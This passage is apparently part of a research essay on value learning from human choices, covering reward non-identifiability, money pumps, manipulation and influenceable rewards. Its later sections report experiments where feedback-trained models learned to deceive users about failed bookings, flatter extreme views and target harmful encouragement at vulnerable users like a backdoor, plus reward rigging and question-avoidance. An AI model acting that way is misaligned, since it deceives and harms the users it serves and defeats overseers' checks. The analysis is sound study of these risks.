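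Classifying a case as a non-attitude depends on a judgement about which differences could matter. Ghafouri and colleagues do so if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, which is close to requiring that a preference have one of Broome's justifiers. They also treat two prompts about tampering with a nuclear reactor as equivalent, although only one of them mentions ignoring alarms. A rater who scored them 100 and 0 was surely inconsistent, but a smaller gap might have reflected a real difference between the prompts.

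These decisions affect the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. That doesn't prove the consistent raters were right, since someone who gives everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer model of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because it would treat a rating with no information about values like one that is informative only under a particular wording. A rating with no information should be discarded, but one that depends on wording requires a decision about whether the wording matters.

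Developers can also give the reward model the context explicitly. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) starts from Amartya Sen's distinction between value judgements that are meant to hold in all circumstances (basic) and those that are not (non-basic). It divides a reward model's error into error in identifying the context and error in predicting preferences within it. A more detailed context reduces the prediction error but may increase the error in identifying the context. In the extreme case, where the context is a sentence that names the preferred answer, predicting the preference is trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as writing the answer. The tagged score is an example of this case, because the whole problem becomes choosing the tag.

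### Dividing behaviour between a planner and a reward

Engineers can make a bias model more accurate by adding known biases by hand or by learning the model from data (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong. A learner would avoid this issue if it could infer the biases and the reward together, with no assumptions about either.

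In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine their preferences. They call a person's complete pattern of behaviour a policy, π. A planner p is a function that turns a reward function R into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if p(R) = π. For any π and any R, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce π.

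Take the canteen customer again, and suppose she always picks whichever food is displayed first. All of these pairs are compatible with what she does:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches for the first food despite her preferences | Fruit above cake |
| The same planner, with every reward reversed before use | Cake above fruit |
| Picks the highest-scoring food | 1 for the first food, 0 for the other |
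| Picks the lowest-scoring food | −1 for the first food, 0 for the other |
| Picks the first food whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate pairs. The first of the three, which makes her perfectly rational, is the tagged score with the display as its tag.

A simplicity prior, which gives more probability to explanations with shorter descriptions, does not exclude these degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation by the shortest computer program that produces it. A short routine can recover the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, and another can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and these routines take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds only a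 few bits, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would find reasonable takes a longer program to specify than the degenerate ones. It has to include how strong each bias is and, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is plausible but not proven. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest program. Rohin Shah notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every method machine learning researchers use to favour simple models, though he expects those methods to fail too.

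### A hundred choices that follow the frame

The canteen example is simple enough to calculate how many bits each explanation needs. Suppose the customer chooses between fruit and cake 100 times, a coin toss decides which comes first, and she takes the first food every time. Recording a choice takes −log₂ p bits if the model gives that choice probability p. A model that ignores the order can't do better than a probability of one half per choice, so it needs 100 bits.

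Suppose the canteen has recorded 16 features of each occasion, such as the weekday and the display. Identifying the relevant feature takes 4 bits. If the display changes what she wants, the model needs 1 more bit for the food she prefers when fruit comes first and another for the food she prefers when cake comes first. If the display instead leads her to choose wrongly, the model needs 1 more bit for the food she really prefers and another for which display misleads her.

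| Explanation | Bits for the model | Bits for unexplained choices |
|---|---|---|
| The display makes no difference | 0 | 100 |
| She wants whichever food comes first | 6 | 0 |
| She wants fruit, and errs when cake comes first | 6 | 0 |
| She wants cake, and errs when fruit comes first | 6 | 0 |

If every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a saving of 94 bits makes each of the last three explanations about 2 × 10²⁸ times as probable as the first. A learner with a simplicity prior is therefore very good at detecting that the display matters. The prior also rules out a separate tag for each occasion, because 100 unrelated tags would take as many bits as the choices themselves. In this respect it resembles Lewis's presumption against gerrymandered desires.

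But we can't tell from this whether she values the display or is biased by it, because the last three explanations make the same predictions. If she always followed the display, then after 1,000 choices the first explanation would need 1,000 bits and the other three would still need only 6 each. If she followed it only 90 times in 100, each of the three would need about 47 more bits, so they would still be tied. A different programming language might shorten one of the three by a bit or two, and no further choice between fruit and cake could correct the resulting preference for that explanation.

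Armstrong gives an example with the same structure in an informal version of the argument. A machine repeatedly presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button instead. Using the switch is like coercive brain surgery if the machine wants to press the first button, but frees it from a constraint if it wants to press the second. The switch may instead change which button the machine enjoys pressing, in which case the machine is fully rational throughout.

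### What could be added to simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want, or how rational they are, which it can't get from observation alone. Readers of Armstrong's post thought a few obvious assumptions might be enough. One reader proposed that the reward should be simple and the planner quick to compute and good at achieving the reward. This excludes the reversed pairs, whose planners are terrible at achieving their rewards. In the canteen, however, it favours the wrong explanation, that the customer wants whichever food comes first. A customer with that preference succeeds 100 times out of 100, whereas one who wants fruit gets it only when the coin toss puts it first, which is no better than chance. Requiring a competent planner therefore encourages the learner to treat biases as preferences between finer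 outcomes.

Another reader suggested using everyday judgements to rule out many absurd rewards. For example, a man who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich clearly didn't want to stab himself. Armstrong agreed but thought far too many rewards would remain, and that supplying enough examples would amount to specifying the reward by hand. The reader wasn't persuaded, and neither of them tested the proposal.

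The commenter Veedrac objected that people's preferences are real, whatever mathematical functions we use to represent them. A temperature scale can give hotter things lower numbers, but that doesn't make fire cold. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that having a preference is an interpretation we place on an agent. People interpret one another similarly because they share an instinct for empathy, but an AI could lack that instinct and still predict everything we do. Veedrac has a point about the reversed reward, since an observer who understood pain would have a reason to doubt that people seek it. Feelings are less help in the canteen example, where the customer may enjoy the cake and the fruit equally once she has picked them up.

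A more practical suggestion is to compare a proposed value with the person's other values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines that Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the learner knows that he hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation. De Font-Reaulx argues that most values serve others, so a learner can infer some values from the rest. For example, people want a vaccination because they want to avoid flu. If the canteen customer also jogs and avoids sugary drinks, a wish for fruit fits the rest of her life, while a wish for whatever comes first serves no other purpose. This is evidence that taking whatever comes first is a bias, provided the learner has interpreted the jogging correctly and she doesn't simply like being surprised.

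Engineers could instead rule out the explanation that she values the frame itself by leaving the display out of the reward function's inputs and allowing it only in the planner. The learner would then have two explanations left, one implying that it should serve her fruit and the other cake, and her 100 choices would support both equally.

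## How fine outcome descriptions can excuse exploitation and manipulation

Suppose the travel agent runs the money pump on Maurice, who starts with a mountaineering trip, and charges him €1 for each swap.

| Offer | Why Maurice accepts | What he then has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome instead of mountaineering | Rome ≻ mountaineering | Rome | €1 |
| Home instead of Rome | Home, not a coward ≻ Rome | Home | €2 |
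| Mountaineering instead of home | Mountaineering ≻ home, a coward | Mountaineering | €3 |

Maurice ends up with the trip he started with and €3 less, although his finely described preferences are consistent and he followed them at every step.

### An offer that makes things worse

The holidays have the same values as before: 4 for home without cowardice, 3 for Rome, 2 for mountaineering and 1 for home as a coward. Each of Maurice's three swaps gains him 1, for a total of 3. But when the agent brings up the mountains again, the value of the week at home falls from 4 to 1 before Maurice chooses. That loss cancels the three gains, so he ends up worse off by the amount he paid for the swaps. A value learner that judged the agent by whether each choice improved Maurice's position would count the three gains and miss the loss.

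A learner that divides only "home" into separate outcomes has enough information to detect the loss. A learner that labels every outcome with its menu can't compare the two kinds of staying at home, so the only harm it can detect is the €3.

Broome compared the last offer to selling Maurice his own stolen shirt, and concludes that Maurice's losses are not evidence that he is irrational. Filipović objects that if money pumps are supposed to give people a practical reason to obey the axioms, obeying the axioms should protect people from these trades.

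I think Broome is right that the agent makes Maurice worse off, and Filipović is right that consistency doesn't prevent it. An assistant that looks after Maurice therefore has to check more than whether his choices are consistent. If Maurice expects the agent to mention the mountains again, he can also limit his loss to €1 by stopping at Rome, which he doesn't regard as cowardly.

Such losses seem to be rare, judging by the review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig that Filipović cites. Filipović thinks this limits the practical importance of money pumps but doesn't refute the argument. The review may also be weak evidence about software. To exploit someone this way, a trader has to know the person's preference cycle and keep making offers cheaply. Few travel agents can do this, but an app that records every choice and sends offers automatically might be able to.

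### Menus, frames and tastes

The agent could exploit Maurice without manipulating him. Manipulation is influence that changes what a person chooses by bypassing or exploiting their deliberation instead of giving them reasons. The agent would manipulate Maurice if it mentioned the mountains only to shame him into paying, because that would exploit his fear of being a coward. If it mentioned them because a place had become free, it would be giving him something to think about.

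One way to manipulate people is to control the options they have, or the options they believe they have. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes designs that keep people online by manipulating their perception of time and of the choices available. Someone who can't find the button that ends a conversation may continue because they think they have no alternative.

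A system can also manipulate users by controlling how a choice is framed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which examines AI companions, discusses "confirmshaming", where a dialog uses emotional language to imply that the user's action is disappointing. The user can still leave, but leaving now feels like letting somebody down.

A system can also change people's tastes, so that they later choose differently from the same menu in the same frame. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that after people choose between options, they often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. If prompts get somebody to choose scrolling over a walk a few times, that person may eventually choose scrolling without them.

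None of these routes is always manipulative. A shop has to decide what to stock and where to put it, and a cookery course may change what people like to eat. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately encourage fairness and self-control, and that health services try to change people's preferences about smoking. They also conclude that no system that structures interaction is ever neutral.

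Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works, which a record of choices doesn't include. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures the process, which is how readily a model uses manipulative cues, and the outcome, which is how far the model changes participants' beliefs and behaviour. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. A value learner that sees only choices has information about the outcome at most.

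### Prompting someone to scroll

Suppose an app's assistant can send prompts to a user, Lena, who spends her free hour either scrolling or walking. Without prompts she prefers to walk, but after a few prompts about her friends' posts she prefers to scroll. A learner that treats the prompts as part of the outcome has four outcomes to score, and the table shows two ways of scoring them.

| | Scroll | Walk | Best option |
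|---|---|---|---|
| First set of scores, with prompts | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| First set of scores, without prompts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second set of scores, with prompts | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second set of scores, without prompts | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both sets of scores fit everything Lena does. With the first, the learner should send prompts, because scrolling after prompts scores 3 and walking without them scores only 2. The second set subtracts 2 from both prompted outcomes, so the learner should not send prompts, because prompting now leads to a score of 1 and not prompting leads to 2.

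Adding any constant c to both prompted scores leaves the fit unchanged. The learner should send prompts if 3 + c is greater than 2, that is, if c is greater than −1, but Lena's choices provide no evidence about c.

Observing how reliably Lena chooses doesn't help. Under the bias model that allows only random errors, with β = 1, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. That difference is 2 in every row of the table, so both sets predict that she will scroll 88% of the time with prompts and walk 88% of the time without them.

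The learner needs to determine whether Lena prefers scrolling after prompts to walking without them. Neither context offers her a choice between these two outcomes, so this is a non-practical preference, the kind people are asked about in Dreier's test. More data from the two contexts won't reveal her preference.

An engineer might try to avoid the problem by making the scores in each context average zero. With the choice probabilities above, the scores would be 1 and −1 in both contexts, so prompting would seem to make no difference. But suppose the prompts work so well that Lena scrolls 98% of the time. The prompted scores then differ by about 4, so they become 2 and −2, and the learner should send prompts. This rule favours whichever context produces the most predictable choices, so it would rate a compulsion as an especially good outcome.

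A learner that leaves the prompts out of its outcomes faces the same tie as in the canteen. It has no reason to prompt Lena if it decides that she is mistaken when she scrolls, but if it decides that she is mistaken when she walks, it can treat prompting as a correction. The coarse description alone neither excuses the prompts nor rules them out.

Lena could rate each evening out of ten, which would give the learner numbers to compare, but it would still have to decide which of her ratings to use. She might give an evening of scrolling a 9 while the prompts are still arriving but a 3 the next morning, and give a walk a 7.

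### Rewards that a system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this decision with a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything in them that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores under different θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

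In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. He returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing.

If each step counts as Bob evaluates it at the time, influencing him for three steps earns

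−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Over any period longer than two steps, the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that use reinforcement learning have an objective much like this one, because they add up clicks as people make them.

The calculation depends on the same unknown constant as Lena's. If we subtract 100 from both of the conspiracy theorist's scores, he gives 0 to seeing more theories and −200 to being left alone. He still prefers the theories by 200 points, but influencing Bob now earns −100 over three steps, so the system should leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues assume the scores are known, which makes the problem easier than it would be for a real learner.

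They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can favour changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what people thought before the system influenced them |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
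| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Makes systems less capable, and still allows quick forms of influence |
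| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer selects | Requires a judgement about which state is right |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

The unknown constant added to every score from one cognitive state can change which actions are best under only two of the eight objectives, real-time reward and final reward. Under these two, the system's actions help determine whose scores count, so the system can gain by turning the person into someone who gives higher scores. The other six objectives have different problems.

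A system that optimizes initial reward can't gain by changing the evaluator, but following a person's initial preferences can still be bad for him. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. The system would encourage him to write and keep encouraging him, even though he would then rate every day −10. Similarly, if the system first learns Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him a conspiracy theorist.

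ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It accepts a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. It then rejects any plan that another acceptable plan improves on. For Bob this leaves only inaction, because in his natural state he objects to the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

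A system that plans only a short way ahead can't use manipulation that needs many steps, and it may not have time to benefit from changing someone. But it can still use clickbait, which works in one step and whose main downside, the user's loss of trust, comes later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Longer horizons, however, can give a system more reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the horizon is long enough, a real-time objective favours irreversibly changing a person when the changed person's average reward per step would be higher than any the original person could get.

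### Adding the cognitive state to the outcome

One could describe each outcome more finely by including θ, so that a single, unchanging reward function scores "a conspiracy video for a conspiracy theorist" separately from "a conspiracy video for natural Bob". Carroll and colleagues consider this and find that one must still decide where each score comes from. If the video's score comes from Bob as he is when he watches it, the learner has adopted the real-time objective, under which it should influence him. If the score can come from somewhere else, the finer description doesn't determine where.

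They also describe a case with the same numbers as Bob's that most people would probably judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on future evenings when she is too tired to want it. If the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone, no rule that uses only the numbers can get both cases right.

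Diana's trainer and Lena's app both change how someone spends a free hour, and a learner could use the same kind of finer description to justify either. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller account of each case might distinguish them, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant and include it in the reward. Their argument is strongest against general-purpose objectives. A designer who knows that the system only offers exercise plans can choose an objective that suits Diana, but a chatbot may serve both people like Diana and people like Bob.

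### Preferences that develop alongside an assistant

Kanwal and Tran build on this kind of model and treat alignment as the problem of governing how people's preferences develop. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. These distinctions give a learner the same kind of evidence about Lena as the canteen customer's jogging did. If she has been trying to get fit for years, walking serves one of her commitments, while scrolling may satisfy only a passing want.

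But the layers can conflict without manipulation, as when someone gives up a lifelong ambition because they have stopped enjoying it. Long-term commitments can change, so a system with enough time might influence those too. Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to be coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed by people on reflection, and kept within limits that guard against manipulation. The last condition can't define manipulation, because applying it already requires a way of recognising manipulation.

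A second model concerns assistants that follow their users' values too faithfully. In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would suit current conditions. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the person's values:

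M(next) = (1 − λ)M + λV.

Meanwhile, experience moves the person a fraction w of the way towards E, and the assistant pulls the person back a fraction α of the way towards M:

V(next) = V + w(E − V) + α(M − V).

The full model also includes the influence of friends and some random exploration. If those are left out and conditions change at a steady rate, the equations imply that the person ends up 1 + α/λ times as far behind as they would be without an assistant. With α at 0.4 and λ at 0.1, the lag is five times as large. If the assistant updates its estimate faster, with λ at 0.4, the lag only doubles.

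People in the model use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values. If the estimate and their values are out of date in the same way, people keep relying on the assistant, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. They conclude that an assistant should adapt how strongly it follows its estimate. But their equations don't cover Lena's prompts, because M only tracks values she has already held. The equations can represent an assistant that keeps her as she was, but not one that gives her a new taste for scrolling.

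Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems influenced real people. When GPT-4 had basic demographic information about the people it was debating, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. In another study, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Those conversations may have worked by giving people evidence, which would be persuasion and not manipulation, so an AI's persuasiveness alone doesn't measure how manipulative it is.

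### Experiments with systems that learn from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model trained only to please users would learn to manipulate them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, learned from the conversations that got especially good or bad feedback, and repeated the process. The experiments used about 128,000 starting situations of four types.

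| Situation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Supporting the wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hiding the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Getting the user to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
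| A user asks a political question | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Other language models played the users. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a post about the experiments, a model rated each reply from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

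Most users in the therapy chats were then assumed to give harmful encouragement bad ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that had to give everyone the same answer would gain from encouragement only if each vulnerable user's rating rose by more than 49 times as much as each other user's rating fell. A model that can identify the vulnerable users can encourage only them and lose nothing with the other 98%, so any rise in the vulnerable users' ratings is enough.

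This resembles splitting "encouragement" into "encouragement for a dependent user" and "encouragement for an independent user". The distinction fits the ratings perfectly, and a learner that treated ratings as evidence of what people want would infer that it was giving each person the right answer. Williams and colleagues compare this personalisation to a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue triggers it.

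Personalisation also has benefits. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) reports that personalised models do 15 to 30% better than others on one set of tasks, and argues that averaging people's preferences serves minorities badly. Gârbacea accepts that manipulation is a risk but thinks developers can manage it by applying the same safety limits to everyone. The 2% result suggests developers would have to test those limits on the most vulnerable users, since average behaviour could look fine.

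The learner has the opposite fault in the booking task, where it draws too few distinctions. The user can't see whether the tool worked, so when told that the ticket is booked, they give the same rating whether or not it is. A finer description would reveal the lie here, whereas in Lena's case it helps to justify the prompts. So limiting detail in general wouldn't stop manipulation.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, gives an example in which the model plans to describe something as a necessary evil, present quitting as a bad idea and leave out the negative consequences. Such reasoning may not show what produced the reply, but it does show that a model can give a well-meaning explanation for almost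 any behaviour that training has rewarded.

The main weakness of the study is its simulated users. Williams and colleagues call the third task unrealistic because trying something harmful always gave users a good experience. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when the researchers allowed up to ten, so the experiments reveal little about slow changes in taste. Wen and colleagues did use human raters in a 2024 study, and found that training on feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites OpenAI's account of a case of sycophancy, or excessive agreement, outside the laboratory in April 2025, after which the company rolled back a version of GPT-4o.

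Standard tests may not detect harmful behavior that a model has learned. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it, though they did improve the test scores.

Williams and colleagues also had a second AI remove conversations it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about tickets. Instead, it learned to talk users out of their trips with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The same question would be helpful from an assistant that could book the ticket and had just seen a storm warning.

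## Constraints a value learner could adopt, tested on the same cases

The filter that stopped the booking assistant from lying didn't stop it from manipulating users in another way. Designers who filter behaviour have to recognise each new kind of manipulation. They could also limit what a value learner may infer from people's choices, so that it can't count a manipulated choice as a success.

### Five people and six rules

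The cases of Maurice, the dessert guest, Herb and Lena can all test such limits, but none of them involves a system changing someone's tastes for the better, as Nadia's does. Nadia spends her Thursday evenings watching television and asks her assistant to find something else to try. It books ten piano lessons. Before the lessons, she would rather watch television than play, and she can't say whether she would like to become someone who loves playing. After the tenth lesson, she would rather play. The teacher has hidden nothing from her, she could have stopped at any time, and a year later she is glad she went.

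Nadia's choices have the same pattern as Lena's. Playing and television can have scores of 3 and 1 after the lessons, and 0 and 2 without them, just like scrolling and walking in Lena's case. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, as Carroll and colleagues found with Diana and Bob.

Suppose a learner wants to act on one claim about each person:

- Maurice: a week at home is better after refusing Rome than after refusing the mountains.
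- The dessert guest: a small apple is better when it leaves the friend a big apple than when it leaves an orange.
- Herb: a Fiat share is better when the alternative was Renault than when it was Volkswagen.
- Lena: scrolling after prompts is better than walking without them.
- Nadia: playing the piano after lessons is better than watching television without them.

A good rule would let the learner act on the claims about Maurice, the guest and Nadia, but not on those about Herb and Lena. Herb wants only a high return. Suppose analysts expect Fiat to return 5% a year, Renault 4% and Volkswagen 3%. A learner that believed the claim about Herb would buy Volkswagen whenever the alternative was Fiat, which would cost him €200 a year on €10,000.

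| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Feature list | Before the learner sees any choices, its designer lists the features that the reward function can use. Outcomes with the same listed features get the same score. |
| Reasons list | The designer lists reasons and whether each makes an outcome better or worse. Two versions of the same thing, such as a week at home, can get different scores only if a listed reason favours one of them. |
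| Confirmation rule | The learner can use a distinction only if the person, asked outside the context concerned, says that they draw it and which outcome they prefer across contexts. |
| Simplicity penalty | Every distinction costs points, and unnatural or complicated ones cost more. The learner uses a distinction only if it saves more points by explaining choices. |
| Control rule | If the learner's actions can change a feature, the learner can use that feature to distinguish outcomes only if the distinction passes the confirmation rule. |
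| Trading rule | If a series of paid trades returns someone to what they had at the start, the learner must reject any description that scores the end above the start. |

Feature lists and simplicity penalties are common in machine learning. In welfare economics, Bernheim and Rangel's ancillary conditions serve the same purpose as a feature list, because the analyst decides which features can't make an option better or worse. The control rule resembles several published designs. The other three rules are new applications of ideas from philosophy, namely Broome's justifiers, Dreier's questions about non-practical preferences, and the money pump.

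### What each rule implies

The verdicts depend on what the designer puts into each rule. Here, the feature list contains activities, places, money and what other people receive. On the reasons list, cowardice, being pressured and leaving a friend the worse fruit make an outcome worse, and skill makes it better. The simplicity penalty uses the same point scores as the earlier comparison of Maurice and Herb. "Open" means the learner can still adopt either the claim or its opposite.

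| | Maurice | Dessert guest | Herb | Lena | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Feature list | Reject | Accept | Reject | Open | Open |
| Reasons list | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Confirmation rule | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Simplicity penalty | Accept | Accept | Reject at first, later accept | Open | Open |
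| Control rule | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Trading rule | Reject | Accept | Reject | Open | Open |

The feature list gets Maurice's case wrong because it doesn't include cowardice. Every week at home gets the same score, so his preferences stay circular and the assistant has to ignore one of them. The designer could add cowardice, but a designer who thinks mountaineering is reckless might leave it out on purpose. One who worked for Volkswagen might add loyalty to a brand, and the list would then allow the claim about Herb. The list also doesn't settle Lena's and Nadia's cases, because it gives each activity a single score. The learner must then treat some of their choices as mistakes, and as in the canteen, it can't tell from the choices which ones are.

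The reasons list gets every case right, but its designer knew the cases in advance. If Maurice would feel silly rather than cowardly at home, the list gives the wrong result, and adding unpleasant feelings to it would make Herb's hatred count too. The result for Lena depends on how the designer classifies the prompts. If they count as pressure, scrolling after prompts can't be better than scrolling without them, and she already prefers walking to that. But if they count as welcome news from friends, scrolling after prompts can score above walking, and the app should send them.

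In Nadia's case, a list of the features that can distinguish outcomes can settle a comparison that her choices leave open. Skill is on the list, so the learner can distinguish playing after the lessons from playing before them. Nothing on the list distinguishes television after the lessons from television without them, so the learner treats those two outcomes as the same. Since Nadia prefers playing to television after the lessons, the learner can infer that she also prefers playing after the lessons to television without them.

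The simplicity penalty can't settle the comparison, because two equally simple descriptions fit what Lena does:

scrolling after prompts ≻ walking ≻ scrolling without prompts

walking without prompts ≻ scrolling ≻ walking after prompts.

Each description splits one activity by whether prompts came first. The learner should send prompts if it splits scrolling, but not if it splits walking. The same two descriptions are available for Nadia. The penalty also allows Herb's distinction once he has completed his cycle three times.

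The trading rule rejects every split that repairs a cycle, reasonable or not. Suppose Maurice's scores are 1 for staying home after refusing the mountains, 2 for mountaineering, 3 for Rome, and 4 for staying home after refusing only Rome. He starts at home with a score of 1 and pays a cent for each move to the next outcome. He ends with the same week at home and three cents less, but under this description his score has risen from 1 to 4. Herb's scores have the same form, so the rule must treat the two men alike.

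The guest passes the trading rule only if the friend's fruit counts as part of the result, because the guest ends up with the small apple again but the friend now has a big apple instead of an orange. So before applying the rule, someone must decide when two results are the same, which is the decision the rule was supposed to help with. A weaker version would let the assistant keep Maurice's description but forbid it to run or recommend such a series of trades. That would protect his money without ignoring his fear of being a coward. Neither version helps Lena, because nobody charges her for a trade.

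The control rule gets Herb wrong because the broker, not the learner, decides which shares to mention. The confirmation rule does better because the learner has to ask Herb about his preference at breakfast, with no broker present. If he wants only a high return, he will say he prefers Fiat at 5% to Volkswagen at 3%, whatever else was on the list. If he still prefers Volkswagen, he wants something besides a high return, and the claim may be true after all.

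The confirmation rule also works for the dessert guest if the assistant asks in private, since a polite guest may not tell the friend how much they wanted the big apple. It gets Nadia wrong because she can't answer in advance. Since the assistant arranged the lessons, the control rule gets her wrong for the same reason.

### Designs that stop a learner from gaining by influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while already acting on it. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can get the larger reward by asking the mother. The paper's term for such learning is "riggable". If the parents always agree, it doesn't matter whom the child asks, because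 the answer reveals something the child can't change. Learning of this kind is "uninfluenceable".

Stopping a learner from changing the expected result isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. "White wins" and "black wins" are each still its goal half the time, but the program now only has to lose, which is much easier. Similarly, a regulator who checked only the overall share of users who consented wouldn't notice if an app had changed which users consented.

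Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened without the learner. If engineers tell a system to maximise whatever reward function an envelope contains in an hour, the system can write its own function and put it in the envelope. It gains nothing by doing so if they instead tell it to maximise whatever function the envelope would have contained had they never switched the system on.

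Their experiments also suggest that a learner may avoid asking questions. In one test, both parents would have recommended medicine. Until the agent asked, its reward was the average of the rewards for the two careers, so it avoided both parents and went for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 when measured by the career its parents would have recommended. An agent that relied on what the mother would have said earned 0.9. A value learner that gave itself partial credit for unconfirmed claims would have a similar reason not to ask Lena about the prompts, so the confirmation rule should give such claims no credit.

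*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies a similar idea to "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's preferences, which are easy to harm on purpose and for which it is hard to say what we want. The method evaluates each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. If the default is to send Lena no prompts, the learner must calculate as though she still valued walking at 2 and scrolling at 0, so it gains nothing by using prompts to change her tastes.

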